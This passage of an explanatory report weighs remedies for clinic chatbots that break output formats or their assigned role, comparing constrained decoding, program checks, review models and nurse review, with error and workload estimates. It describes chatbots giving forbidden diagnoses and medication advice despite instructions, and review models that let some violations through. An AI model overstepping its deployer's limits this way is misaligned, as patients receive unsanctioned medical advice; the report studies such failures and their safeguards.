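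Including examples in the prompt helps but doesn't solve the problem. Adding five raised the scores of nearly all the models in BRIDGE. Shen's prompts included two examples and the full schema, but the models still broke the format in 8% to 14% of cases. Lee and colleagues found that examples and descriptions of the format recovered little of the accuracy that open models lost.

Fu and colleagues found that repeating an instruction can raise compliance but lower accuracy on maths problems. A clinic could try repeating its ban on diagnosis after the patient's message, but should check whether the chatbot's advice gets worse.

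Shortening the list of instructions probably matters less for the clinic, which has only about six. It could still remove some by having its software add the bullets and labels, so that the model only has to write three short pieces of text. For the tumour-board documents, software similarly places the model's text in a fixed template.

### Role violations and misread questions

The table shows which remedies could catch the six faulty replies to the clinic's patient, assuming the review model gets the system prompt as well as the conversation.

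| Faulty reply | Constrained decoding | Program check and retry | Review model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | Only the labels | Yes | Yes |
| Empty placeholders | Yes, if the schema bans curly brackets | Yes | Yes |
| Private appointment she can't afford | No | No | Probably |
| Lesson on diabetes | No | No | Probably |
| Diagnosis | No | No | Probably |
| Advice to take metformin with food | No | No | If it checks what she asked |

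Constrained decoding could prevent the chatbot from ever giving a diagnosis if the clinic limited its output to sentences that a clinician had approved. But the chatbot then couldn't answer questions the clinician hadn't foreseen, and it could still choose the wrong sentence.

Prompts and training can also reduce role violations, though less reliably. In earlier tests, instructing models to follow privacy law or to resist unsafe beliefs reduced those failures, but most remained. Google added a checker to its intake assistant for this reason, but some forbidden advice still got through.

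A clarifying question can prevent a misreading before the chatbot answers, though it adds a message. But Hua and colleagues found that models told to ask first may still miss the question that matters. A list of required details should help, since the clinical calculator chatbot rarely failed to ask for a missing value. For example, the clinic could require the patient's other medicines and have a program hold back the advice until that field is filled in. This works for details the clinic can foresee. For others, software could use a field for missing or unclear information, like the one in the admission-note study's schema, to generate a question for the patient.

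When these remedies fail, a person has to take over. Shen proposes human review for records that still break the rules after three retries, which would be about 100 in 10,000, but didn't test it. Having a nurse read every reply flagged by a review model would create much more work. Suppose 1% of 10,000 replies break the role constraint, and the model catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the good replies. The nurse would have to read 1,080 replies to find 90 violations, and 10 would still reach patients. Letting the chatbot revise flagged replies first would reduce the nurse's work but could also make some of the 990 good ones worse.

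The patient also has to wait while a reply is in the queue. An hour may not matter for a tired patient who has missed a tablet, but it might for the patient with the sore calf after a knee replacement. The software should therefore immediately send her a fixed message with the ward's number and the emergency signs.
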